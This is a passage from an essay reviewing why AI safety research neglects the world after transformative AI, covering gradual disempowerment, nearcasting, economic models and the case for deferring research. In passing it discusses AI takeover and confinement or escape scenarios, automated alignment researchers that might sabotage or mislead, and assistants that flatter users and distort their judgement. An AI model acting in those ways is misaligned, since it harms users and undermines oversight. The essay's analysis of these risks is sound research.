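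The usual takeover story also requires little imagination about what comes after the takeover. If everyone is dead, nobody needs to explain how wages, elections or schools work. Researchers could therefore find this story easy to picture and still be unable to picture a transformed world with people in it. The takeover case shows that a vivid description isn't enough to attract most researchers to a problem, but vivid descriptions of the world after transformative AI might still help.

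### Problems that are hard to test

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a blog post, accuses most safety researchers of "streetlighting", or working on easy problems instead of the ones likely to determine whether humanity survives. The term comes from the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The post takes the accusation as given and doesn't try to convince people who disagree. It illustrates how the habit might form with an imaginary researcher called Carol, who considers a hard problem, finds no starting point within a few seconds, flinches and goes back to something easier.

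Carol's thoughts run into a "blank wall" because she knows what the problem is but lacks a first step. A vivid scenario would not give her one, so her difficulty is different from the prediction wall, despite the similar wording.

Critics replied that much of this so-called streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. Engineers often make progress by solving an easier version of a problem first, as long as they eventually get to the hard version. The critics also thought it was reasonable to move from theory to experiments once there were models worth experimenting on. One doubted that researchers flinch at all, since the field tends to reward people who point out new difficulties. Even some of the defenders accepted that the wish to publish distorts what people work on.

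Both sides assume that researchers prefer problems on which they can tell whether they are making progress. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why progress is easier to judge in experimental alignment research than in conceptual research. Experimental research looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Often the only way to test conceptual research is for people to think about it, which is a comparatively weak test. Questions about the later period are mostly conceptual, and nobody can yet observe the society they concern.

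Interviews suggest that many researchers share this preference. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. There was no consensus, but relying too much on theoretical argument was among the most common answers. Interviewees were most excited about interpretability, governance and tests of models' outward behaviour.

*If you don’t feel deeply confused about AGI risk* gives a more personal account. Its writer had talked individually to about 75 people on research fellowships, mostly in AI governance. Some of these conversations drifted towards very large questions, such as how bad an extreme concentration of power would really be. The writer usually ended these by admitting that such questions were extremely hard and exhausting to work on. The people in these conversations had thought of the questions without a scenario to prompt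 them, but they lacked a way to make progress.

### Products and tools

Safety researchers could also move away from the later period because of where they work. One critic describes a "prosaic capture" in which AI companies, as their models improve, hire more and more safety researchers and give them product-safety work. The researchers do this work willingly because it is difficult, interesting and increasingly important. The more speculative questions that used to dominate discussion of alignment gradually get less attention. Better models speed this up even outside the companies, because it seems natural to study present systems as they come to resemble the powerful AI that people used to argue about in theory.

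AI tools could have a similar effect. Many safety researchers now rely on AI agents to write code, run experiments and comment on ideas. Projects that suit these agents go quickly, while researchers who choose topics the agents handle badly look slow beside their colleagues. Since most researchers use the same few tools, they would all drift toward the same topics. If the agents are good at experiments on language models and poor at reasoning about unfamiliar societies, the period after transformative AI will lose researchers without anyone deciding against studying it.

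Both mechanisms are plausible, but the argument for them is mostly speculative. Staff numbers fit prosaic capture, since the largest group in Arb Research's estimates includes many people who turn raw models into products. But many of them may never have considered working on anything else, in which case the companies didn't capture them. Tracking whether researchers change topics when they join or leave a company would be more informative. The companies' needs also can't explain why university and non-profit researchers seldom write about the later period, unless those researchers hope to get jobs at the companies.

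If employers and tools are an important cause, the remedy is mainly funding. Funders could reserve a substantial minority of their grants for unfashionable ideas and deliberately support research that language models do badly.

### Researchers who give their reasons

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI explicitly addresses only some of the risks it identifies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse by people, misalignment (when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes by a system, and structural risks, but covers only the first two. It deals with AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" for future work.

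The main justification is "approximate continuity", Shah and colleagues' assumption that AI's general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, developers can prepare for the next few steps, test their methods as models improve, and deal with more distant dangers when they come closer. Another reason is that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the plan favours safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. A third is that work on distant problems may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

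This plan is hard to attribute to a failure of imagination. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing the human level, and they think automated research could set off a runaway cycle of improvement. Among the plan's limitations, they mention that AI scientists might invent technologies that favour attackers over defenders. They also explain why they leave out much of the later period.

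Their reasons are open to criticism. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, and they accept that automated research might leave very little time to react to new problems. Capabilities could therefore grow smoothly and still pass through several stages in a few months, before anyone finished the work they had postponed. Continuity is also little reassurance about harms such as gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI improved at a steady rate.

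Gradual disempowerment would largely count as a structural risk, which Shah and colleagues define as harm from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. They exclude these risks partly because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't create alone. So their plan leaves out a typical later-period danger because of who would have to solve it, regardless of when it might occur. This choice is deliberate, but it also reflects their employer's position. They concentrate on the research they consider most important for a company building frontier AI, and describe governance as at least equally important.

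Another reason many researchers postpone work on superintelligence is that they expect AI to do it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work over to AI once systems start to improve themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that automated researchers could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if they are not trying to sabotage anything. This is because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check.

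### Nearcasting

*Nearcasting* means answering strategic questions about transformative AI while assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. A nearcaster might ask what a company should do if it expects to build such a system within a year, using roughly present methods, and can delay its release by six months to two years.

Advocates offer three main arguments for this approach. A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ. It also focuses on worlds where transformative AI comes soon, where people will have the least time to think and earlier preparation will be most valuable. And if researchers repeat the exercise every few years, they can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from the changes.

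Nearcasting takes its name from *nowcasting*, in which election analysts, for example, estimate who would win if people voted today. Critics object that the comparison makes nearcasting sound more reliable than it is, because nowcasters in politics and meteorology can check their estimates against results and have a record of success, while nearcasters have nothing comparable. One critic proposed calling the method "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. The advocates had already conceded that their feedback was poor, and argued that any feedback is hard to get in this field. The objection is a good reason to trust nearcasts less, but it is an even stronger reason to distrust detailed conclusions about the later period, which will take longer to check.

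In nearcasting, deliberate choice is hard to separate from lack of imagination, because its advocates favour a sudden transition from a familiar world partly because it is easier to picture concretely than most alternatives. They also expect reality to differ from the scenario in important ways and intend to consider those differences afterwards. Starting with the near future is defensible for people who do both steps, but it creates a bias if they become absorbed in the scenario and never consider the differences.

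### Imagination fails at short range too

Researchers have also failed to foresee near-term events. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post about the period when AI becomes transformative, gives two examples. Many people worried about AI risk did not expect a "ChatGPT moment", when a product would suddenly show the public how fast AI was advancing and make ambitious policies easier to propose. They also spent a lot of time on whether a superhuman system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet, but companies connected their early general-purpose systems to the internet themselves because it was profitable.

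The writer noticed the same mistake in Covid forecasts. They had predicted large differences between countries with and without lockdowns, but people who heard that hospitals were full stayed at home without an order. In each case, forecasters followed one trend and forgot that people would react to it. This produced an "incongruent" future, such as one in which everyone knows somebody with the virus but restaurants are still busy. The writer admits that some of this may be hindsight. One reader called the error "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how much people will respond to a danger they can see.

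Lack of imagination is a weaker explanation for the tilt toward near-term scenarios if researchers also imagine the near future badly, because a failing that affected both periods equally would give nobody a reason to prefer the earlier one. Researchers may well be worse at imagining the later period, which differs more from anything people remember. But they turned to studying chatbots in large numbers once chatbots existed and anyone could test them, as the tractability explanation predicts, and not because they had pictured chatbots accurately in advance.

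Sotala commented that some people had predicted part of this. In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that companies would have financial incentives to release increasingly capable systems, so confining an AI would probably be of limited use. Sotala returned to the subject in a 2018 book chapter. Another reader, who had bought the book but never reached that chapter, complained that it was hidden in chapter 22.

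## Can the world after transformative AI be described well enough to study?

Several people have tried to describe the world after transformative AI in detail. Their attempts are a practical test of the prediction wall, although nobody can yet check them against events. A description can be worth studying even if it isn't a forecast, as long as its premises are explicit and its reasoning is clear enough for a critic to find a bad step.

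### Four kinds of reasoning

One approach is to follow incentives to an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing what they do. Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) describes two speakers at a July 2025 workshop who disagreed about whether governments would still look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied that if there are only two states, they have an equilibrium that maintains welfare. The method didn't settle the question, but it turned a vague worry into a narrower disagreement, partly about how many states are competing.

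Economists more often take a standard model and change one premise. Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, and works out what happens as computing power expands. The economy automates every task that growth depends on, though people may keep some inessential ones. Wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If $2,000 of computing could replace a year of an accountant's work, an accountant could not expect to earn much more than $2,000 a year. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing much faster than the workforce. In a simplified version, if all human work is worth as much as one unit of computing, workers receive 1 per cent of income when the economy has 99 other units and 0.01 per cent when it has 9,999. Labour's share can shrink in this way without wages falling,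 because the rest of the economy grows faster than wages do.

Arguments from selection concern which competitors would predominate, whatever anyone wants. The researcher Joe Carlsmith spoke at the same workshop about "Locusts", who want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. Suppose that locusts double every year, while a rival civilisation devotes a tenth of its effort to art and leisure and doubles only nine times in ten years. If they start out equal, the locusts are twice as numerous after a decade and about a thousand times as numerous after a century. According to Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), Carlsmith distinguished two disadvantages that could slow the better-behaved side. One is the extra expense of developing and deploying aligned systems, and the other is that its values may rule out some profitable actions.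 The argument works only if these disadvantages are unavoidable. A patient civilisation could keep pace by reinvesting everything for now and enjoying its wealth later.

Physical limits apply no matter who is in charge. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, industry would heat the planet as much as the sun does after about thirteen years. Well before then, industry would either stop growing, move into space or make the surface uninhabitable. The calculation can't show which of these would happen, but it rules out a long boom on an otherwise unchanged Earth.

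### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues posted in January 2025, relies mainly on incentives and selection. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people to run them. People control these systems explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because little gets done if enough of them refuse to take part. As AI replaces human work and thought, both forms of control weaken, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

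In the economy, the pressure comes from competition. A company that insists on human managers loses business to a rival whose AI managers are faster and cheaper, so even owners who would rather keep people in charge hand decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests an earlier stage. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but the assistants distort their users' judgement, important work could drift away from human values while humans still do part of it.

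The cultural mechanism is a change in which ideas survive. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves would shrink or disappear. Once AI does the work, a society can adopt ideas that are bad for people without becoming poorer or weaker. AI systems may also provide most of people's stories, arguments and companionship.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and automates its police and civil service has less reason to listen to the public. The public also has fewer ways to make it listen, since strikes have little effect when nobody needs the strikers' labour.

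Losses in one area make the others harder to defend. For example, a company can spend profits from AI on lobbying, and favourable laws then increase its profits. In the first *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* (2025), Douglas wrote that he used to illustrate this loop with AI systems doing the lobbying. By then the AI industry was putting about $100 million into American politics, with people doing the work. Culture matters too, because voters who have come to see human decisions as slow and error-prone are less likely to use their remaining influence to restore human decision-making.

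The remedies are much less developed than the diagnosis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three research priorities: distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, looking for tipping points, and measuring which interventions work. But even for military AI, the concept still lacks a formal framework, and people might not notice the decline until they had given up their authority.

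### Could aligned AI protect people's interests?

Suppose everyone owned some capital and had a highly capable AI representative that faithfully pursued their interests. The representative could invest their money, monitor the government, and warn them about any policy likely to leave them powerless. People would do almost none of the work and still get what they wanted.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, uses this idea against each part of the argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments can tax the wages. People with money still dominate the demand for culture, even if AI dominates the supply. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them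 that they were about to lose control, and Davidson doubts that they would keep competing until that happened.

He accepts that most people could lose their influence, since only a minority would own much capital. But he considers this an extreme concentration of power among humans, a different problem from humanity losing control altogether. He guesses that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because people would use millions of fast AI systems to fix the problem.

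Part of the dispute is about what counts as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to well-aligned systems, given how selfish and incompetent people often are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the compatible point that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On this view, the number of decisions AI makes is a poor measure of disempowerment.

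Defenders of the paper reply that competition happens on many levels at once, so agreeing to stop a race may require large sacrifices even from people with excellent advice. They also question what "aligned" means, since a system can do what its developer wants, and resolve conflicts between those wishes reasonably well, without representing each citizen. One defender imagines a government with a slightly superhuman system whose instructions are a compromise between world peace and the national interest. Rival factions keep editing the instructions, and the system ends up helping a particular power structure grow while everyone else is permanently marginalized.

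The main question seems to be whether ordinary people will get AI representatives that are both loyal and as capable as the ones governments and companies use. If they do, the objection succeeds. Solving the technical problem of alignment would make such representatives possible, but it would not give anyone a right to one or the money to run it.

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario he could. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People adopt ideologies that excuse their dependence on AI, and a shrinking minority insists on truthful systems. He found the result more convincing than he had expected. So a critic could find the weak step in a description of the later period and repair it, which would be impossible if nobody could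 think usefully past the wall.

### A society that stops changing

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* starts from a similar premise but emphasises a different danger, that existing power becomes permanent. It assumes that labour-replacing AI does nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so human work has almost no market value.

Talent is hard to buy today. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. The best people are few and hard for investors to identify, and many care more about a mission than a salary. AI would remove these difficulties, because once one AI proved to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who could afford the computing power could run copies of it. People who were rich when labour-replacing AI arrived could then turn money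 directly into results, and poor but gifted rivals could no longer beat them.

Governments would also have less reason to be generous, because they would no longer need the educated workers and prosperous consumers who have made states strong since the industrial revolution. A basic income might keep everyone comfortable, but the essay considers a large redistribution of wealth unlikely because past reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. In its best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, with AI in place of oil, where people are important because of what they or their families did before AGI.

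Many readers took this as a warning about inequality between people, or as advice to save money. But a note now placed before the essay explains that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money, and that the main concern is that society would have less reason to care about humans at all.

The industrial revolution is a counterexample to the claim that current owners would keep their wealth and power. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections beforehand, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. If AI follows this pattern, today's rich may lose their position too, but that would not help anyone else if AI systems, or the few people who control them, take their place.

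### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson, Vinge's critic in the 1998 debate, went on to write the most detailed description so far of a later period. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of "ems", or emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to scan a brain and run the copy before they built human-level AI by any other route. He then applied standard findings from economics, physics, psychology and other fields to questions such as where ems would live, whom they would trust and how they would spend their leisure.

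The reasoning often proceeds in small steps. An employer who can copy a good worker cheaply will keep making copies until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware. Most ems would then descend from fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. Many would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a tenth-of-a-second delay on a long-distance call would feel like nearly two minutes. To avoid such delays, they would crowd into a few dense cities. The economy might double every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two, although it would feel like centuries or more to the ems. Biological humans would live outside the cities on investment income, as long as ems continued to respect property rights.

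Hanson's main premise now looks wrong, because companies have built powerful AI by training models, not by scanning brains. His conclusions about friendship, status and work culture depend on ems having human psychology, so we can't confidently apply them to other kinds of AI. His argument about wages holds up much better, because Restrepo reaches nearly the same result without assuming that the workers are copies of people.

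This suggests that detail is a poor measure of how useful a description is. Each extra step adds a chance of error, so if ten independent steps are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all are right is only about 35 per cent. Researchers can still learn from a detailed description if they ask which conclusions would hold under several different premises.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, looks beyond human-level AI by describing much less of the world that follows. Genewein and colleagues ask how AI itself might develop after that point, and mostly leave its effects on jobs and politics to others. They consider four routes to superintelligence, several of which could happen at once. Developers could enlarge existing kinds of system, discover a new kind, combine many systems into collectives, or have AI improve AI.

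Their forecasts start from *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently programs use it. Over the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, equivalent to a threefold increase in hardware. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute ten billion times, so for every AI system that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people on Earth.

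Growth in spending is the least likely part to last. At 2.5 times a year, spending would rise by a factor of about 9,500 in a decade, so a budget of $100 billion would become several times the size of the present world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also work out what happens if only costs keep falling. If the cost of running a fixed task falls fourfold every year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best systems stopped improving, the mental work they do now would become a cheap commodity. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization" and consider some degree of it highly plausible.

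Progress beyond today's abilities is harder to predict. If AI speeds up AI research, growth could become *hyperbolic*, meaning the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, but in reality something runs short and the curve flattens into an S-shape at a level nobody knows. Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty widens so fast under this kind of growth that an average forecast may not help with decisions. They recommend tracking measurable signs instead, such as how much AI research has been automated, and they turn each possible obstacle into a research question.

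This description is the best supported, because it extends measured trends and shows the arithmetic, but it is the least informative about how people would live. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that predicting how cheap mental work would affect employment requires further assumptions, and assumptions of that kind are the easiest part of the other descriptions to challenge.

### Familiar institutions in an unfamiliar world

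Sceptics object that descriptions of the world after transformative AI change the technology but assume today's laws and institutions will remain. One critic raises this objection with animal-welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AGI to make cultivated meat viable but farm lobbies to keep blocking it. The critic argues that an intelligence able to replace human labour and judgement everywhere would hardly leave the politics of 2026 in place. The critic expects either that AI progress will slow down or that the future will become radically strange, and sees no plausible stage in between where transformative AI coexists with factory farms. The critic is equally doubtful that shareholders would keep their shares.

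In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit makes the related complaint that economists' models change a few quantities but assume the structure of society stays the same. This assumption was mostly sound for earlier technologies, when technologists predicted upheavals that never came. He thinks it fails for AGI and that most economic models of the world after AGI are irrelevant or misleading.

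*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, shows how easily the assumption enters an argument. It proposes a legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. Part of its answer is that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But people who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt that those powers would still have much effect.

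Professional incentives help to preserve such assumptions. An economist who replied to Kulveit's post agreed with most of it and described publishing papers on transformative AI as "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risks. Small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Habit matters too. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. He had read or skimmed many arguments that it would be transformed but had not absorbed them. His testimony directly supports the imagination explanation, although he is an economist and not a safety researcher, and it suggests that reading a description of such a world isn't always enough to make someone absorb it.

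The sceptics' objection weakens forecasts about who will own what, including *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* and Davidson's defence of human investors, because they depend heavily on courts that enforce ownership. It weakens *Gradual Disempowerment* less, because that paper predicts that institutions could keep their outward form and lose their function.

The animal-welfare critic borrows a thought experiment that supports this prediction better than it supports a complete break. In it, someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences the five centuries as five years. Daily life hardly changes at first, then changes almost beyond recognition. Yet England had a monarch, a Parliament and law courts in both 1520 and 2020, though their powers were very different.

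Considering only a stalled technology or a totally strange future also leaves out the transition between them and the present. Old laws might survive for only a few years after AI took over most work, but decisions made under them could still determine who controlled what came next. If we expect the future to be stranger than a forecast implies, we have reason to trust the forecast less, but we still don't know which way to correct it. Descriptions with explicit assumptions about law and ownership are more useful, because researchers can vary those assumptions.

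### What followed *Gradual Disempowerment*

If the imagination explanation is right, a problem should get more work once someone has described it vividly. The publication of *Gradual Disempowerment* is a rough natural experiment for this. One of its writers had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies how a good future after AGI might work, and almost nobody had thought about it in detail. The paper then named one version of the future after AGI and described how it could come about.

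ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a version as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). At least nine later papers draw on it or discuss it, two from 2025 and seven from 2026. Some, such as Sahoo's workshop paper, make it central, while others, such as Genewein and colleagues' paper, mention it in passing. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites it while arguing that people will outsource decisions until making their own seems illogical. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns the economic part into a flowchart that runs from capable AI to people who cannot afford to survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism and points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

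Members of the same group organised the July 2025 workshop and a second in San Diego that December, and announced a third in Berkeley for May 2026. Other organisers held the workshop on science and society after AGI at a machine-learning conference in April 2026, and the Foresight Institute's *After AGI* was a satellite event of ICML 2026 in Seoul. There is no evidence that the paper led to either of these last two events.

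There is also some evidence of new staff and students, but no total for funding. ACS Research, which led the original paper, advertised jobs on gradual disempowerment in October 2025. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes the literature as "small but growing". It came out of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and four of the original paper's writers mentored GideonF. After taking a course, Collins gathered the main works in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*.

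Interest in the online updates faded quickly. Douglas's LessWrong post list shows four roundups between October 2025 and January 2026, and no more by June. The first received 121 points from readers and nine comments, and the fourth received 38 points and no comments.

Activity increased, but this is weak evidence that the description caused the increase. The paper's writers organised or supervised much of the later work, so the increase partly reflects their own effort. AI also improved rapidly over the same period and the safety field was growing, which would probably have drawn more people to the subject anyway. *When Autonomy Breaks* appeared only two months after the paper, and its writer may well have started it before the paper came out. A better test would compare gradual disempowerment with similar later-period problems that nobody described during those two years.

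Earlier descriptions complicate the story further. Collins traces the idea to a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Davidson also notes the resemblance. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper and said he had been trying to make a similar case "with little success". Hanson's book was far more vivid than any of these, but it doesn't seem to have led to a comparable series of workshops and papers. The 2025 paper may have prompted more work because it was written in an academic form, had several energetic writers, and reached readers who already used capable AI every day.

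The follow-up work also fits the tractability explanation. *Who's in Charge?* is among the most empirical of the nine papers, and it examines conversations with present-day models. Four months after the original paper, Douglas published a list of *Concrete Research Projects* and explained that much of the interest in the paper had been about solutions, which it had said little about. His posts in 2026 include experiments on whether AI personas copy themselves and how models differ in their sense of identity. These experiments may bear on disempowerment in the long run, but researchers can run them on current models.

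## Which later problems need work now, and which can wait?

Some parts of the world after transformative AI may not be worth studying yet, even though people can already describe them well enough to do so. Suppose nobody will need rules for dividing up other star systems for at least fifteen years, and within ten years AI systems will write better rules in an afternoon than people could in a decade. Working on those rules today would then waste time, however important they turned out to be.

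*Deferral* means leaving a question to later people or AI systems that will be better able to answer it. If deferral is right for most later problems, the emphasis on near-term research is sensible, whatever caused it. But that emphasis does harm if some of those problems need years of preparation.

### The case for deferral

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo on AI strategy, makes the fullest argument for deferral ("punt" here means postpone). Strategy researchers now have more open questions than they can answer, but AI and growing human attention to the subject will eventually make the world much better able to answer them. Research done before then will be a tiny fraction of the total, and most of it will have made little difference. The exceptions are research that informs decisions people must make before then, and research that makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better.

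In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue mostly against deferral but accept the case for it in drug discovery. If AI is about to greatly speed up the search for new drugs, a chemist who screens candidates by hand will mainly help patients who need treatment before the AI arrives.

The memo's early period ends when capacity for strategic research has grown about a hundredfold, so events during it depend on the order in which AI acquires its abilities. If AI becomes good at strategy soon, people can hand their strategic questions to it before much else has changed. If it first becomes good at engineering and persuasion, people will have to work out largely for themselves how to manage a transformed world. The memo acknowledges that this makes the period odd to think about.

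The memo still encourages research on the period from the end of the early period until the world economy has grown about a hundredfold, because people need some idea of what comes next to know what position to aim for. Most of the change still to come probably lies beyond that, past the "foresight horizon". This horizon depends on how much the world has changed rather than on calendar time. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold, but if it doubled every year it would take less than seven.

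For problems of the later period, the memo's default is to postpone a question unless there is an active reason to work on it now. Applied to particular fields, this usually divides them in two:

- **Law.** Designing a legal system in which people coexist with superintelligent agents can wait, because nobody knows whether such a system will matter. Rules for weaker AI agents can't.
- **Alignment.** Plans that drop a superintelligence into a world otherwise like ours can mostly wait. Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems can't.
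- **AI welfare.** Deciding exactly how companies should respond when a model reports on its own feelings can wait. It is useful now to ask when systems that matter morally might appear, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse.
- **Space.** Agreements about who gets which galaxies can wait, though some work on concepts and coalitions might be worthwhile.

The memo also makes two exceptions to its rule. A question that seems able to wait may still deserve a little effort now on a first answer, in case that judgement is wrong. And some later questions, such as how beings of vastly different abilities could live together in healthy ways, may need many years of thought in which each step depends on the last. Running more AI systems in parallel would help less with such a question than with one that can be split into pieces.

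### Problems with early deadlines

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

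People and their institutions would not speed up to match. In another version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. During such a period, people would face what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "grand challenges", developments that force important, hard-to-reverse decisions. AI takeover is one, and others include new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, the moral status of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and damage to society's ability to reason.

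They then consider the obvious objection that aligned superintelligence could deal with all the other problems. They reply that waiting for it would fail in several circumstances.

Some problems arise before AI is advanced enough to help solve them. For example, people who want to seize power could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. They would already have money, positions and allies, so this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself. If they succeeded, they would control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

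Other problems arrive late but can be influenced early, partly because early decisions set precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty, has remained effectively unchanged for almost sixty years, so the next agreements may still be in force when companies start to compete for asteroids.

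Slow institutions are another reason to start work on some problems now. A superintelligent lawyer could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments might still take years to negotiate and ratify it. Politicians serve fixed terms, and companies take months or years to replace a chief executive. When superintelligence arrives, the people in charge will therefore be those whom voters and boards have already chosen, with whatever understanding of AI they already have.

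Finally, some bargains are possible only behind a *veil of ignorance*, while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they might lose the race to superintelligence. Both could prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, because the first fifth is worth much more to a country than the last. They could agree in advance that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might now support rules against one small group taking complete control, but those who end up in that group will later resist them.

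Preparation can also improve the help AI gives. Researchers could collect good data and define questions clearly, so that AI becomes useful for a given problem a few months sooner, which would be a long time during an intelligence explosion. Governments could change procurement and privacy rules that would otherwise keep officials from using the best systems. Developers could decide whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or challenge them. Most of this work would fall under the memo's exception for anything that speeds up or improves AI help.

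MacAskill and Moorhouse also name problems that can mostly wait, such as nanotechnology and technology for altering human preferences. They expect both to come late, but want at least a few people to develop expertise in them in case they affect other challenges.

Most of their examples of early deadlines concern agreements, appointments and habits, whereas the memo is about research. One reader of the memo pointed out that AI could enormously speed up strategy work, which is almost all thinking, but that other preparation, such as building systems to detect new diseases, has unavoidable delays. So the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Still, research meant to inform a slow process has to be ready in time for that process. If diplomats are going to negotiate a space agreement next year, anyone who hopes to improve it needs a proposal now, even though a better one might be easy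 to write in 2035.

### How much value does early work lose?

The first reader to comment on the memo quantified the disagreement. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a problem before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 per cent chance that it will do almost none. Work done today keeps about a hundredth of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it keeps slightly more than half.

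More generally, if *p* is the chance that the help comes in time, work today keeps this fraction of its value:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/100

| Chance that AI help comes in time | Value that work today keeps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |

The size of the multiplier hardly matters. If AI has a 90 per cent chance of helping in time, early work keeps 10.9 per cent of its value if AI does a hundred times as much, and 10.0 per cent if AI does a million times as much. Nearly all the remaining value comes from the possibility that AI does nothing useful in time. Whether to wait therefore depends much more on how likely superintelligence is to do this particular job before the deadline than on how much it could do.

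The commenter concluded that a problem's timing should be one factor in choosing what to work on but shouldn't rule anything out. A discount of half is easy to outweigh, because the best project in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another. Outweighing a discount of nine-tenths is much harder but still possible.

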